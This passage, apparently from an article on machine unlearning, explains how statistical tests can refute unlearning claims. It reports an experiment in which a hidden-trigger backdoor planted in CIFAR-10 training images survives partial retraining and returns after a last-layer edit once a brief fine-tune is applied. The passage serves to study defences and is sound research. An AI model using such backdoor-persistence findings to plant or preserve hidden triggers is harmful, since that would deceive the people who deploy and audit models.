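The correction can also run on top of the original network without changing its weights. That may suit a company that sells only predictions, but any information about the deleted records stays in the weights and could be exposed if they leak.

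### Where tests are enough

Tests are well suited to refuting a claim. Under (1, 0.00001)-unlearning, an observer who starts with even odds can correctly tell whether a model was unlearned or retrained at most about 73 per cent of the time. If an attack reliably does better, the operator's claim is false, whatever the proof assumed. Tests can also compare methods, as long as researchers use the same strong attack on each one and retrain several models to measure how much retraining itself varies.

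Tests can also be enough when nobody is trying to find out whether a record was in the training data, as with the mislabelled web pages that Nguyen, Oikawa and colleagues unlearned.

Retraining may not be the right target in such cases. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues altered 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images so that a hidden pattern would make the network give a label the attacker chose. They assumed that the defender had found only a tenth of the altered images. After retraining without that tenth, the attack still worked 76 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the pattern, because the remaining altered images still taught the network to respond to it. Editing one layer of the network reduced the success rate to between 1.5 and 7.8 per cent.

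That measurement is the one that matters to a defender who never trains the network again. But the earlier layers still contained the pattern. After an edit to the last layer, one training step on 120 clean and 8 altered images restored the attack's success rate to between 76 and 100 per cent.
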